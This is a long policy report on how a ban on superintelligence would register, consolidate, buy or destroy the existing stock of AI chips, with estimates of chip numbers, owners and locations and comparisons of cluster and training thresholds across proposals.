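# What a ban on superintelligence would do with existing AI chips

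## What a ban on superintelligence would have to do about existing chips

Superintelligence usually means an AI system substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build one. Some researchers want governments to forbid this, at least for now, because they think nobody yet knows how to control such a system and that it could cause human extinction. The detailed proposals for a ban rely mostly on restricting computing power. Developers train the most capable AI models on many thousands of specialized processors called AI chips, so a government that controls the chips can largely control the training.

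Manufacturers have already sold millions of AI chips, and those now in use have few security features that would let an outsider check or limit what they compute. A ban that dealt only with future production would leave those chips with their owners. Anyone drafting a ban therefore has to decide whether owners must report their chips, move them, sell them to the state or give them up for destruction.

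### Chips, training and units of computing power

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. On this work, it is typically tens to thousands of times faster than the central processor of an ordinary computer. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). In mid-2025, one Nvidia H100, among the most common AI chips, cost about $30,000 and drew roughly as much power as an average American home. The H100 figures come from *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

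A modern AI model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers, up to trillions of them, that determine how it responds to an input. Training is the computation that sets or changes those numbers. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chips can generally do both, which complicates a ban because a data center that serves a harmless chatbot today could train a forbidden model next month.

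Analysts measure the computation in a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, with each number taking up 16 binary digits. US export controls use a related measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16, or 15,840.

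*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft of a ban, would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspection of every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The inspection threshold limits how quickly uninspected chips could reach the prohibited amount of computation. Scher and colleagues assume that a cheater would use 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed, but would keep the chips busy only half the time. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours.

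The H100-equivalent is a rough unit because it measures only speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, published an index for comparing inference hardware that also includes memory and communication between chips. Scher and colleagues use only operations per second because they judge that memory matters less for the training they want to stop.

### Why the proposals control hardware

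Anyone with a copy of a trained model can make another, and training methods spread even more easily, through papers and people who change jobs. Chips are physical objects that few firms know how to make. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Scher and his co-authors work, published a *Summary* of the draft agreement in May 2026. It says the reason for regulating hardware is that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while most AI chips depend on three companies. Nvidia designs them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC needs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself on this subject, is less confident than MIRI that international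 restraint can work, but he also considers dependence on one supply chain a significant source of leverage.

That leverage applies only to future chips. TSMC can refuse an order, but neither TSMC nor ASML controls a chip that a data center bought in 2023.

Hardware controls also weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a cluster could train a model that once required 81 times as many chips. They would therefore also ban some AI research, which they say is normally a bad idea but necessary in this case.

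### The existing stock and the flow of new chips

The installed stock is every AI chip already made and still able to work, and the flow is the new chips that factories add to it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, treats them separately because they call for different methods. Inspectors can follow new chips from a handful of factories to the buildings where they will run. For old chips, governments have to rely on owners' declarations and then search for whatever the owners left out. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, because a small data center looks like any other commercial building.

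One argument against searching for existing chips is that a government could build controls into every new chip and wait for the old ones to become a negligible share of computing capacity. In early 2026, Luke Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that capacity from AI chips had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, today's chips would make up about 30% of the world's capacity in a year and 3% in three years, even if none of them broke. Slower growth would only delay the decline. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of that year, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s. Old chips also wear out, typically after three to six years, according to Epoch AI.

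Scher and colleagues reply that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not from their share of the total. If owners hid 1% of a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, they would have 150,000, whether the rest of the world had 15 million or 500 million. On the assumptions used above, a cluster of 150,000 could in principle exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about two hours.

The reply seems right for any ban that works as intended on new production. If inspectors track every new chip, or if production stops altogether, the only unmonitored chips will be old ones. How many hidden chips a ban can tolerate depends on its training limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach that higher limit, compared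 with 28 hours for the limit in the draft.

A government also cannot easily add controls to old chips remotely. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could decline to update a chip's firmware, and that with present technology inspectors must know where a chip is before they can verify what it does. They doubt that voluntary reporting would solve this problem, because the US and Chinese governments would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Even advocates of built-in controls accept that existing chips need a separate policy. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose security hardware that would let a chip enforce agreed rules on its own use, but they still call for a census and a register of chips made without it, and a recall of some of them for refitting.

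The share does matter in one case, when legal AI projects keep advancing under supervision. A hidden project with 1% of the world's chips may then fall steadily further behind them and give its owner little military or economic advantage. If legal projects stand still, the hidden one can catch up and pass them. The argument about absolute numbers is therefore weaker against a managed slowdown than against a complete stop, where it applies fully.

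### Register, consolidate, buy or destroy

Governments have four main options for a chip that already exists.

Registering existing chips means recording what they are, where they are and who holds them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of all its chip clusters above the 16-H100 threshold, with locations, types, quantities and serial numbers where available, and would update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect most existing capacity to come under control through declarations rather than investigation.

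Consolidating chips means bringing them together in declared facilities that are few enough for inspectors to cover. Under the draft agreement, a large data center would stay where it is, remain privately owned, and admit inspectors. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger building, where their owners would keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The other two options end the owner's use of the chip. In his 2026 essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, machine-learning researcher David Krueger recommends both. He proposes that governments buy out the companies involved, pay people who hand in unaccounted-for chips, "perhaps with a big mark-up", and get rid of the advanced chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues give destruction a much smaller role. Their draft treats a broken or surplus chip as a working one until inspectors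 certify that it has been destroyed, so that nobody can remove chips from the records and keep them.

A government could combine all four. It would register the chips first, because it cannot price, move or destroy chips it has not counted. The largest data centers would then become declared facilities and keep their chips where they are. A university or small firm with a few dozen chips could choose between moving them to a shared site and selling them to the state, which would destroy any it did not want to guard. A standing offer to buy chips, with no questions asked, might bring in some that their holders had not declared. Police and inspectors would look for the rest. They would either place what they found under monitoring or dismantle it, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest for hidden capacity.

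### A permanent ban, a halt and a slowdown

The word "ban" covers three policies, and how existing chips should be treated depends on which one a government has chosen. A permanent ban forbids superintelligence for good. A halt forbids it until stated conditions are met. A managed slowdown lets development continue toward superintelligence at a pace that governments agree on and check.

Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt large-scale training and some research, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI models. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They leave open the exact terms for lifting the restrictions but suggest several: years of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that its methods would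 work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. They chose to keep existing chips rather than destroy them as a compromise between safety and political viability, and they concede that a country that broke the agreement could move faster with chips than without them. They also say that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet.

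In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which recommends a slowdown. The project is a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, an earlier forecast of a race to superintelligence. *AI 2040*, the announcement of Plan A, presents it as a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the central bargain a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and send both to data centers that each side can audit. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans, and use AI systems at that level to work on alignment.

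Plan A opposes waiting much longer than that. According to Alexander, the concerns are that the deal would eventually collapse, that better technology would make cheating easy, and that a secret project with well over a decade to work would succeed using the roughly 1.5% of chips that Plan A expects inspectors to miss.

The plan also calls for many more chips. It would hold back progress in algorithms and let computing capacity grow because, as a co-author explains in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, algorithms leak to secret projects and chips do not. According to Rodriguez and Cox's account of an 80,000 Hours interview about the plan, a covert project using smuggled chips could not then keep pace with the open ones. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this piles up "dry tinder", because if the deal broke down, companies could use all the extra chips for the research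 it had been holding back. Because of this concern, the follow-up post suggests working out a version that limits chips instead.

Neither of these plans is a permanent ban. Krueger's essay comes closest, since he would try to stop anyone from resuming work on more powerful AI hardware and names no condition for starting again, though he does not call the measure permanent. Much of the detailed work on registering and finding chips would still apply, because a hidden cluster is as dangerous under a permanent ban as under a halt. The reasons for keeping chips apply less well. Scher and colleagues want them for running today's models, which a permanent ban could also allow. But Plan A would also use them to build the next generation of AI, which a permanent ban would forbid if it led toward superintelligence.

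## How many AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are

By the end of September 2026, manufacturers had probably sold AI chips with the computing power of about 40 million H100s. Five American companies own most of that capacity, and most of it is in the United States. Public records contain much more information about who bought the chips than about which buildings they are in.

### The size and growth of the stock

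The 40 million figure is an extrapolation from Epoch AI's sales data, last updated on 24 November 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put cumulative sales at about 16 million H100-equivalents in September 2025 and about 20 million three months later. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over a year, which would raise the 16 million to about 42 million. Alternatively, the total can be estimated from quarterly sales. Companies sold about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, and if quarterly sales then kept growing at their recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, the total reached about 39 million by the end of September 2026. Both estimates use the same sales data, so their agreement does not rule out an error in the data.

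Older totals are still in circulation, including the 15 million from January 2026 and 20.2 million for sales up to the end of 2025. In late July 2026, the New York Times wrote of "about 20 million A.I. chips" in the world's data centers, a passage that Chip Briefing's *Weekly* reprinted. Sales had probably passed 30 million H100-equivalents by then.

Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the new capacity sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.6-fold a year. It grew about sixfold in 2023, which helps explain why Emberson's average since 2022 is higher, at 3.3-fold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. At 2.6-fold annual growth, a ban that started a year later would apply to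 more than twice as much capacity.

### How Epoch AI makes the estimate

Most manufacturers do not say how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion in revenue from AI computing hardware and related products for its 2025 fiscal year. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's remarks to investors to split such revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an estimated price, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million, slightly above Huang's figure for Hopper and about 15% below his figure for Blackwell.

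The evidence is thinner for other makers. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture, and from what each chip probably costs to make. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman (2025) estimate a total of 2 to 3 million Amazon Trainium2 chips. They based this on two large campuses with about 1.3 million chips between them, which they judged to be about half of the total. For Huawei's 2025 production, they chose the research firm SemiAnalysis's figure of about 800,000 chips over the US Commerce Department's 200,000 because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail.

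Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals where it can, and most of those in *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Applied to the total of 40 million, that range would be 27 to 60 million. The total is probably more certain than this, because some of the errors in the estimates for individual chip models should cancel out.

The estimate omits chips from before 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other makers, along with chips from smaller designers and the unsold inventory of companies like Nvidia. It also counts chips that have since worn out. Epoch AI thinks neither problem changes the total much, since most of it comes from the past two years of sales. But a few thousand uncounted older chips could matter under a ban with a low threshold.

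Many of the chips in the total are not yet running. Installation takes weeks or months, so Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating at that time. A ban would have to count the uninstalled chips too, because their owners could switch them on later. For example, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Craig Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China.

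### Physical chips and H100-equivalents

The 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten describe are actually H100-equivalents. Their source is Epoch AI's ownership data. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares chips at 8-bit precision rather than 16-bit, but for most chips the ratio to an H100 is about the same at either precision.

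The number of physical chips also matters, because inspectors would have to count and label each one. Huang's figure of 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips, plus about 2.5 million Trainium2s and about 1.25 million Huawei chips, gives a total of nearly 11 million by late 2025. That total excludes all TPUs, all AMD chips, and Nvidia's older and China-only models.

AI chips differ widely in computing power. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs as many operations as 2.3 H100s, a Trainium2 about two-thirds as many as one H100, and Huawei's Ascend 910B about a third. Average computing power per chip is rising as new models replace old ones. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that TPU shipments grew by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled. Those TPUs had the computing power of about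 2.5 H100s each, on average. A cheater would therefore have to hide fewer new chips than old ones for the same computing power.

TPUs made up about a fifth of all sales to the end of 2025, measured by computing power. Trainium2 accounted for about 8% and Huawei for 3% to 4%. Nearly all of the remaining two-thirds came from Nvidia. AMD's AI chip revenue in 2024 was about $5 billion, a twentieth of Nvidia's.

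### Owners, users and hosts

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers, owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Their share was 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter, and Meta about a tenth.

The companies that train the best-known models are mostly tenants. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading American developers were using in December 2025:

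| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
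| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

Together they used about 6 million chips, less than half of those running. The rest did work such as ranking posts and advertisements, serving smaller developers' models, and research in fields like biology. Most of the chips that a ban would have to register are therefore not used by the companies it is mainly meant to stop. That may change, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the rest of the world.

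The company that runs the building can be neither the owner nor the user of the chips. For the Start Campus site at Sines in Portugal, Epoch AI lists the cloud company Nscale as the owner and Microsoft as the user. A register would need all three names because the host can let inspectors in, the owner can sell or move the chips, and the user decides what they compute. The user can also change quickly. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for its own models.

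### Which countries the chips are in

American companies often build data centers abroad, so Epoch AI's ownership figures do not show where chips are. The group's *AI chips* uses customs records and data on domestic production to locate them, and reports that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

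A deal between the two governments could therefore cover the roughly 82% of the stock that is on their own territory. Covering the other 18%, around 7 million H100-equivalents if the shares still hold, would require the cooperation of other countries. Some of those chips are in very large data centers. One at Nusajaya in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100-equivalents by January 2026, and Epoch AI expects one in the United Arab Emirates to have 2 million by 2028.

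Estimates of China's total vary because they count different things. Chinese companies owned 1.12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, just over 5% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's ownership data. This figure includes official purchases and Huawei's output but excludes rented foreign capacity and smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria reached a total of about 2.7 million in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by adding up shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and estimated access to Western clouds.

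A colleague of Zakaria's tried to check that number by estimating how much computing China's AI services and training runs need, which came to at least about 558,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming that only 20% of the fleet is working at any moment, the colleague estimated a total of 2.8 million. That total is close to Zakaria's figure but only weakly supports it, because it depends almost entirely on the 20% assumption. The total would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%.

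Data on individual Chinese sites are poorer still. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little. A government negotiating a ban with China would start with an uncertainty of millions of H100-equivalents. Negotiators could reduce this uncertainty by leaving out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, since those belong in the host country's register.

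### Chips without a named owner

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to a named company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China but not broken down by company, and 3.36 million are in a category called "Other".

Most of the owners in that category are probably not secret. Epoch AI thinks the most important are smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, and there are at least dozens of these. The category also includes businesses that buy their own chips, national laboratories, and projects supported by governments outside the United States. The 3.36 million is what remains after subtracting every known owner's chips from estimated sales, so errors in those numbers affect it. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which had inflated "Other" by about 1 million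 H100-equivalents.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest training limit in any of the proposals, in about 12 days on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed.

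The figure is also doubtful as an upper limit. It is a judgment about sales up to 2025, and the stock has roughly doubled since. It also assumes that chips with a known buyer can't be used for cheating, though a government could order a well-known company to under-report its chips. Knowing who bought a chip also doesn't establish where it is, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the 20.2 million to particular facilities.

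### Large sites and small clusters

Epoch AI's list of large data centers has grown since then. At the end of May 2026, it included 37 operating sites with a total of about 7.3 million H100-equivalents, around a quarter of all capacity sold by then. Seven of the sites held half of the 7.3 million. The largest, Meta's Prometheus, had about 760,000.

The list covers only some of the big sites, so the real concentration must be greater. The five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's capacity. If their sites averaged 50,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the size of the typical site on the list, their 2025 holdings would fit in fewer than 300 sites.

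Companies build at this scale because a large training run needs many chips exchanging data quickly. The computation used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. China's sites are smaller. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia one of China's largest. It has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, currently the largest site.

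Small clusters are far more common because a useful one costs much less. Two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers reach the 16-chip threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft. One of Nvidia's current racks, which has 72 Blackwell chips and costs roughly $3 million, far exceeds it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. These counts include data centers of every kind, many with no AI chips, but they suggest how quickly the number of clusters rises as their size falls.

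Small clusters hold little of the world's computing power. Ten thousand clusters with 100 H100-equivalents each would hold 1 million, or 2.5% of the present stock. Medium-sized sites matter more, since 2,000 sites with 3,000 each would hold 6 million, or 15%. Inspectors could monitor most of the world's computing power by visiting a few hundred places. Under a 16-chip threshold, most of their remaining work would be at thousands of small sites, and any of these with at least 100 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP within a few months.

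## Which processors a ban would cover

A ban can apply to individual chips or to clusters. A chip rule covers every processor above a certain speed, wherever it is. A cluster rule covers any group of chips whose combined speed passes a limit, so an owner may keep a few fast chips but not many. US export law has relied mainly on chip rules since October 2022, while Scher and colleagues use a cluster rule. The choice matters most for gaming cards and old data-center chips, which are slow individually but fast in large numbers.

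### Thresholds for a single chip

The US export rules rate a chip by its Total Processing Performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, hence the 2. An H100 performs 495 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,840. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. The calculation uses the highest speeds the manufacturer advertises, excluding any gains from skipping zeros.

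A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters. Without it, a manufacturer could split one controlled chip into several smaller ones that each fall under the speed limit. The rules combine the two measures in four ways:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
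| Less strict | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Less strict | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The controls are looser for gaming cards and other chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centers. They apply to these chips only from a TPP of 4,800, and even then exporters can often use a license exception. By Nvidia's specifications, its RTX 3090 gaming card has a TPP of about 2,270 and a density of about 3.6, which would put it in the less strict category of the controls if Nvidia had marketed it for data centers. The faster RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, which is over the limit, so Nvidia made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

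Marketing is a poor test for a ban, because a buyer can use a gaming card for AI however it is marketed. The density test also does not cover some old data-center chips. Nvidia's V100, which companies used to train leading models before 2020, has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5, so it fits none of the four rows.

When nobody trustworthy can vouch for an advanced chip's speed, US rules require the factory to presume that it is a controlled data-center chip. One way to rebut the presumption is to show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a count the factory can estimate from the chip's area. Inspectors could use a similar test on unfamiliar chips.

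### Thresholds for a cluster

Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. Their draft defines AI chips broadly, including hardware that wasn't designed for AI but could be effectively repurposed for it, and leaves the precise wording to an annex. Whether chips need monitoring depends mainly on the total speed of the cluster. A set of chips needs monitoring if its owner could configure it to train or run AI and it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, or a TPP of 253,440.

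Chips in separate machines form one cluster if any of three conditions holds:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total.
- They are networked to work on a task together.

Connections outside data centers are generally slower than 25 gigabits a second, so the bandwidth condition should rarely affect ordinary users. The last condition covers people who train one model across several small sites over slower links. It is also the hardest to enforce, because an inspector can measure a cable's capacity but has to know what two sites are computing to tell that they are cooperating.

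Training across scattered sites is still uncommon. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the largest successful run of this kind at about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. That is less reassuring under a strict limit, because if a frontier model takes about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 0.1% is 5 × 10²³, half the level the draft would prohibit and 50 times the level at which it requires approval.

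Scher and colleagues' examples of covered clusters include one of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, which is about as fast as 180 H100s; a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, which is about as fast as 30 H100s; and three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. Two such servers would not be covered, because they total exactly 16 H100-equivalents and the limit applies only above that.

US law now has a cluster threshold as well. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with a total TPP above 12 million, about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The rule adds to the controls on single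 chips, and Morrison Foerster lists no changes to the TPP thresholds for those.

### Why the draft sets the limit at 16

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly by working out how long a cluster of that size would need to break their training limits. With 8-bit numbers and chips that are busy half the time, each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. For 16 of them, the times are:

- 10²² FLOP takes 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
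- 10²³ FLOP takes 73 days.
- 10²⁴ FLOP takes two years.

The draft requires approval for training above 10²² FLOP, a threshold that someone with 16 uninspected chips could cross in just over a week. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far appeared harmless. Reaching the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP with those chips would take too long to be practical.

The result is more troubling for the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed when the agreement began. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. An owner of 16 uninspected H100s could download one and exceed the limit in two and a half months. Extending that time to two years would require lowering the cluster limit to 1.6 H100s.

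The times also depend on which chips make up the 16 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100 can't train with 8-bit floating-point numbers. At 16 bits, a set of A100s with the same total TPP would need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Blackwell chips work on 4-bit numbers twice as fast as on 8-bit ones, so a cheater who managed to train on them at 4 bits would need one year. The times differ because the draft's training limit counts operations, and a chip with roughly the same TPP at each bit length does more operations per second on shorter numbers.

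The limit could change after the agreement began. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might have to drop to eight H100-equivalents. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.

### How many gaming cards or old chips make 16 H100s

The table uses the manufacturers' published speeds. The last column gives the smallest number of chips or devices that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents.

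| Processor or device | Released | TPP | H100-equivalents each | Number to exceed 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,840 | 1 | 17 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 51 |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 2,000 | 0.13 | 127 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 2025 | 6,704 | 0.42 | 38 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 2022 | 5,285 | 0.33 | 48 |
| RTX 4060 gaming card | 2023 | 968 | 0.06 | 262 |
| PlayStation 5 | 2020 | 329 | 0.02 | 771 |

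Few households own anything close to these numbers, though price is less of a barrier than it seems. 48 RTX 4090s cost about $77,000 at their launch price of $1,599 each, while 16 H100s cost $500,000. The gaming cards run at half speed when they add up results with the precision that training normally needs, so a fairer comparison would use about 96 of them. Those would still cost less than a third as much as the H100s.

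Memory and communication are bigger obstacles. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, while an H100 has 80 and can exchange data with neighboring chips about 14 times as fast. Astral Codex Ten argues that these differences make a small chip much less useful for training than its raw speed suggests.

Plan A, a proposal for a managed slowdown, leaves consumer hardware alone at first because it estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, more than any government could use in secret. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, Plan A would cap it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. On current trends, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

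This estimate does not apply to a ban with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is hundreds of times below the largest recent training runs. A secret project would need far fewer devices to exceed that limit. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs and ordinary processors out of their study, but they warn that better hardware and training methods that need less communication could make violations possible with gaming cards.

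### Limits in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten also list the limits from other proposals. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) each set a limit above which a cluster would need a license and a higher one above which it would be illegal. Yudkowsky and Soares's book reportedly suggests that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring.

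The table converts these limits to H100s at 16-bit precision. It also shows how long a cluster at each limit would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, under Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

| Proposal or rule | Limit | H100s | Consequence above it | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares (reported) | 8 top GPUs of 2024 | 8 or more | Monitoring | 4 years or less |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Monitoring | 2 years |
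| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | License | 4 months |
| US export rule | 12 million TPP | 760 | Export license | 15 days |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 | License | 12 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 | Prohibition | 28 hours |
| Aguirre | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | Prohibition | 3 hours |

The book's reported limit could be looser than it looks. Nvidia began shipping its B200 late in 2024, and eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s, slightly more than Scher and colleagues would allow.

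Most of the differences between the cluster limits come from the proposals' different training limits. Miotti and colleagues would require a license only for training runs of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, which a cluster just under their licensing limit would take about three years to reach. A cluster just under the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft is one-sixth the size, but would reach that draft's lower training limit in a similar time, two years. Aguirre has the same training limits as Miotti and colleagues but allows unlicensed clusters ten times as large, which could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. A government that took its cluster limit from one proposal and its training limit from another could leave a large gap. For example, under Aguirre's licensing limit and Scher and colleagues' training limit, an unlicensed cluster could do prohibited training in under two weeks.

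### Hard cases

Old servers are fairly easy to classify. Six A100 servers with eight chips each come to about 15 H100-equivalents, and a seventh brings the total to nearly 18, enough for the rule to apply. The owner could not avoid the rule by moving the seventh server to another building, because the draft forbids splitting up a cluster to escape it.

The definition is harder to apply to a university because it does not mention ownership. Suppose two research groups work in the same building and each group has 32 A100s, equivalent to about 10 H100s. Together, their chips would form a covered cluster, though neither group's would alone. The university would therefore have to count chips by location, including those in machines that individual professors bought with their own grants.

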